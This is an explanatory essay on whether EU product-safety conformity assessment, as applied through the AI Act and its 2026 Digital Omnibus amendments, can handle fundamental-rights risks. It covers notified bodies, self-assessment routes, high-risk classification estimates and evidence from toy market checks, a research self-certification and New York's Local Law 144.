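# Can Product-Safety Conformity Assessment Handle Fundamental-Rights and Frontier-AI Risks?

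## How does EU product-safety law work, and why is AI under it?

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before selling a product, that it meets the legal requirements that apply to it. The European Union has used it for decades for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and a CE mark on these goods means the manufacturer has completed it. In 2024 the EU extended this system to artificial intelligence through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act requires developers of AI for certain sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, to assess their software against general requirements, sign a declaration and affix a CE mark.

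Unlike toy-safety law, the Act aims to protect people from discrimination and loss of privacy as well as injury. During the negotiations, its drafters also had to decide how to treat general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Conformity assessment was not designed for either task. How well it can handle them depends on how it works, which is easiest to see with an ordinary product.

### A toy's way to market

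The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation replaces in 2030, contains what EU lawyers call *essential requirements*, which are general demands written in the law itself. To prevent choking, for example, a toy for children under three, such as a wooden truck, must be too big for a child to swallow or inhale, and so must any part that comes off it. The directive gives no measurements and prescribes no test.

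Those come from a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that a European standards body drafts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The three standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, are private associations. Under the toy standard, EN 71, a laboratory twists and pulls at the truck's wheels. The truck fails if any part that comes loose fits entirely inside a cylinder a little over three centimetres across, which represents a small child's throat.

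Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard. But once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, those who follow it enjoy a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities assume the truck meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone proves otherwise. A manufacturer with its own solution must instead show from scratch how that solution satisfies the law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that this second path is so costly and slow that standards are almost obligatory for any firm that wants to stay competitive.

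The truck must next be assessed. If harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and the toymaker has followed them all, it may test the truck itself and declare that it conforms, a route called *internal control*. If the standards leave a gap, or the toymaker has departed from them, a *notified body* must examine a specimen. Notified bodies are independent organisations, mostly private and paid by their clients, that a member state has designated for the work. The rules are stricter for riskier products. For example, a notified body must have some part in checking every lift before it goes into service in the EU.

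The toymaker collects the evidence in a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the truck, and affixes the CE mark. Shops in every member state may now sell the truck, though no public official has looked at it. Officials check toys afterwards, when a *market surveillance authority* takes some off the shelves, tests them, asks for the file and, if necessary, orders a dangerous model off the market or back from the families who bought it.

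This system works well for choking hazards. Choking is a physical event that engineers can simulate with a cylinder, and laboratories in Lisbon and Helsinki will get the same result. The toymaker also knows roughly who will play with the truck and how. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to let most manufacturers check their own products, as long as someone inspects them later.

### What the reforms of 1985 and 2008 were for

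Before 1985, European lawmakers tried to put the technical detail into the directives. National ministers had to agree on it unanimously, and talks on a single type of product could take years. Meanwhile, each country kept its own rules, so a product that was legal in one country could be illegal to sell in another.

The New Approach, which ministers adopted in 1985, limited lawmakers to setting essential requirements and left the rest to standards bodies. It aimed to promote trade as much as safety. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the CE mark signals to consumers that a product offers the same level of protection everywhere in Europe, and it lets the product cross borders without further checks.

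Over the next two decades the directives multiplied, their definitions did not quite match, and some member states supervised their notified bodies more strictly than others. The 2008 reform, known as the New Legislative Framework, supplied a common template with one set of definitions, one menu of assessment procedures, duties for importers and distributors as well as manufacturers, criteria for notified bodies, and firmer rules on market surveillance. Lawmakers now start from this template when they write a new product law, as they did with the AI Act. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the rules on high-risk AI should be consistent with Regulation 765/2008, a central part of the 2008 reform. The framework may soon change again. *Towards the EU Product Act*,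 a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, sets out demands for an upcoming law on product compliance and market surveillance.

### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are the second level, and only they go through conformity assessment. The third level carries transparency duties, so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the last level, for which the Act creates no such duties.

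For high-risk systems, the Act splits responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it in the course of its work. If a firm sells an employer software for sorting job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider is responsible for conformity assessment, and it assesses the system for its "intended purpose". The amended Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Both this concept and the Act's definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, are familiar from product engineering.

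Articles 9 to 15 are the AI equivalent of the rule about swallowing wheels. They require the following of a provider:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** identify known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test whether the measures work.
- **Data (Article 10):** train and test the system on relevant, sufficiently representative data, and look for biases in it.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11):** before sale, write a file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge compliance.
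- **Record-keeping (Article 12):** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** give deployers instructions, and a system they can understand well enough to interpret and use its output properly.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** reach a level of each that is appropriate to the purpose, and keep it there.

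The articles rely heavily on words such as "relevant", "sufficiently" and "appropriate", and give no figures for them. This is normal for essential requirements. The drafters expected harmonised standards to supply the figures and tests.

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first depends on Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. AI that guides a surgical robot is a typical case. Articles 9 to 15 apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, which include toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the rules for those sectors are to add equivalent requirements later.

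The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, narrowed this first route. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B and gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to put matching AI requirements in place under the machinery regulation. It also tightened the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

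A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, whether or not a physical product is involved. The list, which the Commission can amend, covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider must document that conclusion before sale and register the system in an EU database. Most Annex III providers subject to the rules assess their own systems, while makers of Annex I products follow the procedure in their sector's law.

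General-purpose AI models, including large language models, fall under a separate chapter of the AI Act that regulates them by their capabilities. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Providers of these models do not go through conformity assessment or affix a CE mark.

### Rights in a product law

The typical harm in Annex III is the loss of a job interview, a loan or a university place, rather than physical injury. The victim may have been rejected because of her sex or surname, and may never find out that software was involved. The Act nonetheless treats this harm together with injury. Its purpose under Article 1 is a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights". The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The definition of a "serious incident" also includes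 a person's death, serious damage to property and the infringement of obligations under EU law that protects fundamental rights.

Gornet and Maxwell, who traced the history of the CE mark, found that the EU had never used it to attest to respect for fundamental rights before the AI Act. Product law had already expanded from safety to health and then, more rarely, to the environment. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance even allows authorities to stop products that seriously endanger "any other public interest", which could include fundamental rights, though no text makes that explicit. The 2012 regulation that governs European standards mentions health, safety and environmental protection but neither ethics nor fundamental rights. The AI Act therefore went beyond this gradual expansion by asking standards bodies and self-assessing firms to deal with a kind of harm they had no experience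 of in CE marking.

### Why the Commission chose product law

The EU could have modeled its AI rules on other laws that do not involve a CE mark. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 requires anyone who processes personal data to respect people's rights, which data protection authorities and courts enforce. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess and mitigate the risks they create and to undergo audits.

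The EU regulates AI through product-safety law partly for constitutional reasons. It can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to regulate fundamental rights. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, also cites Article 16, on data protection. A law based on Article 114 has to concern the free movement of something, and product legislation is the classic example. Once an AI system meets the common requirements, no member state may keep it out by imposing its own rules on the same points.

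Article 114 cannot be the whole reason, since the Digital Services Act rests on the same article. A more specific reason is that legislators wanted to avoid assessing the same product twice. The maker of a surgical robot already needs a notified body under the EU's medical-device rules. If the AI Act had added a separate procedure, the manufacturer would have faced two assessments, two files and possibly two contradictory results. Instead, Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the product's existing assessment, which is practicable only if both laws share the same concepts and procedures. Legislators restated this idea in the 2026 Omnibus, saying that the AI Act covers risks peculiar to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and opacity, and so complements the product laws without duplicating them.

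This argument is strong for Annex I but weak for Annex III, because recruitment software and credit scoring had no earlier product assessment to duplicate. For these systems, the case for product law has to rest on its other advantage, flexibility. The law states goals, the provider picks the means, and standards bodies can revise a standard without waiting for Parliament and Council to amend the Act. That is attractive in a field where a detailed technical rule from 2021 would have looked out of date by 2024. Gornet and Maxwell recount that the Commission's 2021 explanatory memorandum also presented harmonised standards as a way to put the requirements into practice while reducing costs.

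According to the same memorandum, the Commission drew on ethics guidelines for the content of the requirements. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, had published them in 2019 under seven headings, including transparency, human oversight, and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The Act therefore applies procedures meant for goods to a list of ethical principles. When the Commission explains to the public why AI needs rules, its example is also about fairness rather than malfunctioning machines. It says that nobody may be able to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or someone claiming a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

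### The Omnibus and the timetable

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify the Act. Parliament adopted the resulting law, the Omnibus, on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The Omnibus also reduces paperwork for smaller firms. It requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, cases where a product law in Section A already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that the overlapping AI duties can be dropped.

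The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
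| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

In the recitals, the European Union's legislators blame the delay on late standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and official guidance, and on member states' lateness in setting up their authorities and conformity-assessment arrangements. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much to be justified.

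Without EN 71, a toymaker would have only a sentence about swallowing and inhaling to work from, and would have to devise a test and defend it. In August 2026 an AI provider would have had to do the same for all seven articles, because no harmonised standard for the Act existed. The first, on quality management, appeared that October. Missing authorities are a separate problem, because without them nobody can designate notified bodies or inspect systems after sale.

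The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Omnibus as "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only delayed those demands without changing them. Defenders of the Act could answer that the legislators kept the demands deliberately, since they said they did not mean to lower the level of protection.

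The new dates also determine which existing systems are exempt, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one copy by then may keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment for as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that has never undergone this assessment, because its provider launched it in November 2027 and left its design unchanged. The exemption is not indefinite for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

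## Which AI systems does an outsider check?

A high-risk AI system can carry the CE mark even if nobody outside the company that developed it has examined it. Article 43 of the AI Act determines when a notified body must take part. This depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk and, for biometric systems, also on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards. The table sets out the routes, based on the European Commission's *Article 43* and the Omnibus changes to it.

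| Why the system is high-risk | Procedure | Who examines it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (all listed uses except biometrics) | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Annex III, point 1, in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body, or in some cases a public authority |
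| Annex I, Section A (such as medical devices, lifts and toys) | The procedure in the product's own law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| Annex I, Section B (such as cars, aircraft and now machinery) | The procedure in the product's own law | Whoever that law names |

Seven of the eight areas in Annex III never involve a notified body. The legislators explained in a recital that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety and that the risks in Annex III are different in nature, so outside assessment should begin with biometrics only. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council may block. The Commission must first consider how well internal control protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether there are enough notified bodies.

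### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a firm sells employers software that sorts job applications. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the firm first has to find out whether Article 6(3) exempts its product as posing no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. According to the Act's text, part of which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, a system can qualify in four ways:

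- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

Software that converts CVs into a uniform layout would probably be exempt from high-risk status. Software that ranks applicants would not, because it profiles them by using their personal data to predict how well they will work, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

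Nobody approves the exemption in advance, and national authorities see the provider's reasons only if they ask for them. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have abolished the registration of exempt systems. The decision would then have been recorded only in the provider's files, and a rejected applicant or a journalist could not have discovered that the provider had used the exemption. Parliament and the Council kept the registration in the final text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but shortened the entry so that providers no longer have to summarize their grounds.

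Providers have also had little official help in deciding which systems are high-risk. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* notes that the Commission's guidelines on this were due by 2 February 2026, but in July the software-industry association BSA was still commenting on a draft.

It is hard to predict how many providers will use the exemption. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) mapped potential Annex III systems in the EU's own institutions and found that the institutions reported little profiling. If that is typical of public bodies, the rule on profiling will disqualify few of their systems from the exemption.

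The firm's ranking software is high-risk, so it goes through internal control. Annex VI has three steps:

1. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which lists the procedures it must have for matters such as design, testing, data and monitoring after sale.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the essential requirements.
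3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the software, and its arrangements for monitoring it after sale, match that documentation.

The firm then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, registers the software and starts selling. The first outsider entitled to see the file is a market surveillance authority, which may never ask for it.

This route is the same whether or not the firm follows harmonised standards. On this point the AI Act is more lenient with recruitment software than the Toy Safety Directive is with toys. A toymaker that departs from the toy standard has to bring in a notified body, but a provider of recruitment software that invents its own test for bias decides for itself whether the test is good enough. The provider forgoes the presumption of conformity and would have to defend the test if an authority challenged it, but no one challenges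 it before the software reaches employers.

If the firm later modifies the software substantially, it must repeat the assessment, again by itself. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes in behaviour do not count as a substantial modification if the firm determined them beforehand and described them in the documentation.

### A face-identification system

Another company sells software that searches a stadium's camera footage for the faces of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, which falls under point 1 of Annex III, unlike software that only confirms a claimed identity, as at a passport gate. The company may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications in their place. If neither exists, or if it has applied them only in part, it needs a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction,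 the company needs a notified body for the restricted part.

The only harmonised standard so far covers quality management, so a company that had to comply today would need a notified body to assess its biometric system. That may change before the rules take effect or soon afterwards, because once standards cover all the requirements, the company can choose internal control for the same software. The outside check is largely a substitute for missing standards, and it will probably become rarer as the standards bodies finish their work.

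The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the full procedure for assessment by a notified body. The company applies to a notified body of its choice and must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. The body then examines the company's quality management system and the software's technical documentation.

For the second examination, the body can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant to its task. It can also demand further evidence or tests, and if the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, and it must make a reasoned request.

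If the software meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate. If not, it refuses and explains why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the company must retrain the system before it applies again. After certification, the company must report any planned change that could affect compliance. The body also audits the company periodically. For these audits, it may enter the premises where the company develops the system, and it may test the software again.

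In an outside assessment under Annex VII, the assessor therefore mainly examines documents and an organisation. How much it tests the software itself depends on how far it trusts the tests in the file, and so on its expertise, which a later section covers.

If a company intends its software for a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, it cannot choose a notified body. The market surveillance authority takes on that role, so it must both approve the software beforehand and supervise it afterwards. This applies only on the Annex VII route, so a company that had fully applied the standards could supply face identification to the police on its own declaration.

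The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

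The periodic audits are the largest difference between the two annexes, because Annex VI has nothing equivalent. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, regard this gap as a serious weakness. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which verifies the competence of certifiers, though they write in their own name. They argue that a system that keeps learning can get worse or more biased through feedback from its own use, and that nobody can fully predict a black-box system from a single inspection. How the provider responds to such changes therefore matters as much as the state of the software on the day of the assessment, and an assessor can only observe that response over time.

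Providers under Annex VI have a continuing legal duty to monitor their systems and maintain their quality management, but no one routinely checks whether they do. This objection is strongest for systems that continue to learn in use. It is weaker for a recruitment model that the provider freezes before sale, although even a frozen model can become less accurate as the applicants change.

### A stroke-detection device

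The rule is different for products. For example, software that reads brain scans and tells doctors whether a patient is having a stroke is itself a medical device. Its high-risk status therefore depends on whether medical-device law requires a third-party assessment, as Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, explains in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

That law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by their intended purpose and risk. Software that informs a treatment decision belongs to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as it could here. The manufacturer can have a notified body assess its quality management system and technical documentation, or have the body examine a specimen of the device and then have the device's conformity verified in production. Either way, the body checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements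 in the same assessment. Most class I devices need no notified body, so AI in them is not high-risk under this route and Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to it.

Under the Omnibus, the product's own procedure takes precedence if a system falls under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I. For example, a medical device that infers a patient's emotions would follow medical-device law rather than the rules for biometrics.

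Some product laws let the manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, as the toymaker can. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these products can still be high-risk, although one could read Article 6 as excluding them because they do not "require" third-party assessment. Article 43(3) regulates how manufacturers of high-risk products may use this option, and the rule would have no purpose if none of those products were high-risk.

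The amended Article 43(3) rests on the same assumption. Manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI keep the option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. For a toy with an AI safety component, following EN 71 alone would therefore not be enough.

### What the product laws leave out

Jacobs and colleagues tabulated every product category in the Section A laws and the assessment procedures available for each. Most of the procedures come from the list of modules created by the 2008 reform, which runs from A (the manufacturer does everything) to H (a notified body approves and audits the whole quality system). Annex VII of the AI Act resembles module H1, which adds a design examination to H. Jacobs and colleagues found H1 only in the laws on lifts and cableways.

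The mapping reveals a problem with how AI in products is classified as high-risk. The classification depends on whether the product needs third-party assessment, which legislators mostly decided before they had AI in mind. This seems sensible at first sight, since a component whose failure cannot injure anyone hardly needs the strictest rules. But a product that was harmless enough for self-assessment may become more dangerous when a learning system controls it, and the classification doesn't account for that. The AI Act's legislators acknowledged in recital 64 that sector laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

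Custom-made medical devices are made to a prescription for one particular patient. Except for class III implants, they need no notified body, however dangerous they are, because medical-device law relies on other safeguards for them. Software made for a single patient is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if the patient's life depends on it. This means that Articles 9 to 15 don't apply, so its maker has no duty under the AI Act to test it for bias or design it for human oversight.

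Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction and expect the gap to matter more as personalised medicine spreads. The Omnibus does not close the gap, and it adds an exclusion for products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The legislators did act on another point. The original Article 43(3) added only Annex VII's documentation checks to the product's own procedure. Several modules involve no audit of the manufacturer's organisation. Under modules B and C, for instance, a notified body examines a specimen and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. A notified body could therefore have examined the AI in such a product without checking how the manufacturer managed the AI.

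The Commission's Omnibus proposal required an assessment of the quality management system but dropped the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this merely reversed the problem. Under module H, which concerns the quality system, a product could have reached the market without any outsider examining the AI itself.

Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the Omnibus, and it discusses only the original law and the proposal. The adopted text requires a notified body to assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body can obtain data, order tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model. Annex VII's periodic audits also apply, which neither earlier version clearly provided for. On paper, a notified body will now check the AI in a medical device for longer than any outsider checks a CV-screening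 tool.

However, the audit provisions rely on a notified body. Manufacturers that use the harmonised-standards option do not have one, and the amended article does not assign anyone else to audit them.

### Machinery leaves, medical devices stay

Machinery law had partly solved the problem of the AI Act borrowing its risk classes from product law. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, which automatically made them high-risk under the original AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues describe this as a workaround that succeeded despite the AI Act's own rules, and note that most other product laws have no similar provision.

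Machinery's move to Section B takes it out of Article 43 of the AI Act. According to the recitals, EU legislators wanted to prevent overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which still requires a notified body. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

However, the Commission's mandate to add matching AI requirements to that regulation does not cover the procedures for assessing machines. A manufacturer can still choose modules B and C, or module G, in which a notified body examines an individual machine. Neither route includes an audit of the quality management system, so machinery could miss the audits that the Omnibus has just introduced for the products in Section A.

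A separate proposal would move medical devices to Section B too. The Omnibus did not do this, and its recitals still give the two medical-device regulations as examples of Section A law, so the stroke software stays under Article 43. If the proposal became law, the software's AI requirements would have to come from medical-device legislation, and whether the new audits continued would depend on how legislators wrote them into that legislation.

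### How many systems are in each group?

The available estimates of the high-risk share measure different things. The first comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside researchers and consultants wrote and the Commission used to prepare its proposal. According to Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament who criticised the study's cost calculations, it assumed that high-risk systems would account for 10% of AI investment and stated that the actual proportion was unknown.

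The assumption mattered because the projected cost of the Act depended on it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in 2021 that the Act would reduce European investment in AI by 20%, or €10.9 billion. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that this overestimated how many systems would face strict duties. Neither side had counted any systems when the think tank's author, Ben Mueller, replied in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the dispute depended on what fraction of them would be high-risk.

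The first attempt to count high-risk systems was appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023). The German initiative applied the draft rules of the Commission, Parliament and Council to 106 AI systems used in companies, taken from a library it had compiled in a project with the federal economics ministry. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Unclear cases arose in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where classification depends on the meaning of a few words in the list of high-risk uses.

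These results predate the final Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* grew out of this work and contained 641 systems by September 2024. It carries a warning that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. Applying the exemption could only lower the share.

A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, examined 628 German AI start-ups after the Act had entered into force. It used legal expertise, a language model and manual validation to classify each firm's riskiest use of AI. Of the 559 firms it could classify, 142 (25.4%) had a high-risk use. The share of the whole sample would be 34% if all 69 unclassifiable firms were high-risk and 23% if none were.

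This is a share of firms, and the researchers picked the riskiest use in each, so the share of systems is probably lower. Both studies use only German samples, and they count a tool that sorts a million applications the same as one that few people buy. Still, they suggest that the 10% in the Commission's study was too low, at least as a share of systems rather than of investment.

No one appears to have published an estimate of the share of high-risk systems that providers will assess themselves. Seven of the eight Annex III areas always use internal control, but the share can't be calculated from that, because some areas contain far more systems than others and the number of Annex I products with high-risk AI is unknown. The EU database should eventually provide part of the answer, since most providers of Annex III systems must register there, including those that claim the exemption. It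 will not cover medical devices and other products that are high-risk only under Annex I.

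## How reliable is a maker's own assessment?

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so no inspector has yet had to test a provider's internal control. Evidence on how well firms judge themselves has to come from products such as toys and electronics, which their makers have declared compliant for decades, and from some early experience with AI.

### Toys and small electronics

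From April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities checked toys and small electronic devices sold on four large online marketplaces. According to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, 55% of the products broke EU rules and 84% proved dangerous in laboratory tests. The 84% must refer to a smaller group that the authorities sent to the laboratory, since a dangerous product also breaks the rules.

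These rates overstate non-compliance among European toys in general, because the Commission had announced the campaign as a check on imports that were especially likely to break the rules. The figures combine different failures. A seller that printed a CE mark on the box without assessing anything has broken the law, but its violation is little evidence of how well honest manufacturers assess their products. The campaign also did not compare these goods with ones that a notified body had approved.

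Other campaigns don't test products and check only whether online listings give the information the law requires. In a 2025 sweep, 52% of listings properly identified the manufacturer, rising to 65% on the largest platforms. A 2026 sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces, and 42% did not meet the requirements (The Brussels Times, *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short*, 2026). Yet giving a name and address is one of the easiest duties in product law, and anyone with a web browser can check it.

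The European Commission could have looked for a more representative rate in its *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), which covers 2014 to 2020. The evaluation concluded that the framework had achieved all four of its specific objectives, which concerned the consistency of the laws, the quality of assessment bodies, the clarity of the CE mark and the use of general requirements in place of technical detail. The evidence came largely from surveys and interviews with industry, assessment bodies and authorities, and the review left out the rules on market surveillance.

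To measure safety itself, the Commission used Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. It conceded that the growth of e-commerce and differences between national authorities strongly influence the number of alerts. There were 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024, which could mean more dangerous products or more diligent inspectors. About 36% of them concerned cosmetics, which do not carry a CE mark. Dangerous products also come from within the European Economic Area, which accounted for 1,648 of the alerts, about a third.

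### A research team certifies its own model

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives a detailed account of an AI self-assessment, including the test results. The system assessed was the software behind RIOT, an art installation. A webcam films a visitor's face, the software classifies the expression as angry, afraid, calm or surprised, and the film on the screen changes accordingly. Emotion recognition falls under the biometrics point of Annex III.

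The team used a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which covers six aspects of trustworthy AI. The team examined two of them, reliability and fairness. For lack of time, it left out others it had also rated as medium risk.

The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers rebuilt it. Their replica identified the right emotion out of four 54% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. But tests showed that it gave its chosen emotion an average probability of only about 27%, when 25% would mean no preference. Someone who read only the accuracy figure would have missed this. The training images also had no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for bias.

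The researchers then added a third set of images, used software to estimate the age, sex and race of the people in them, and trained a much larger network. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%. The team did not test both versions on the same set, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the new images.

The exercise clearly improved the software, but the researchers' verdict on it is harder to trust. They concluded that the new model met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness. It was right for nearly 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American ones, a gap they considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, it was right only 46% of the time. They accepted this because they had found no further training data and older people were not the installation's main audience, though they said it would need fixing for other uses. They also counted the model's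 higher confidence as a success, although a model that is 79% confident and 68% accurate is probably overconfident.

The researchers had no standard for how large a gap is too large. They had no product to sell and published their unfavorable results. A firm preparing to launch a product would face the same choices with more reason to be lenient, and would not have to publish such results.

The researchers stress that none of this amounts to legal conformity. The questionnaire is not a harmonised standard, and two of its six headings do not cover all the essential requirements. The exercise also did not follow the legal procedure for internal control, which would not currently be available to this system because too few standards exist for biometric systems.

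### When firms decide whether a rule covers them

Before it assesses anything, a provider decides whether its system is high-risk, including whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. New York City similarly leaves employers to decide whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring and promotion tools. The law, in force since 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for these decisions to notify applicants, have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, and publish the results. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes it as one of the first laws anywhere to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

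New York City's Local Law 144 covers a tool whose score or ranking "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide for businesses. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test. An employer that concludes its recruiters make the real decisions does not have to publish an audit or disclose that conclusion.

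For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition, and an outsider cannot tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios between groups above 0.8, the usual threshold for suspecting discrimination in American employment cases. That may reflect good tools, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them.

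In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's agency had found one. These numbers are too small to give a citywide rate, but they show that reviewers who looked harder found far more. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

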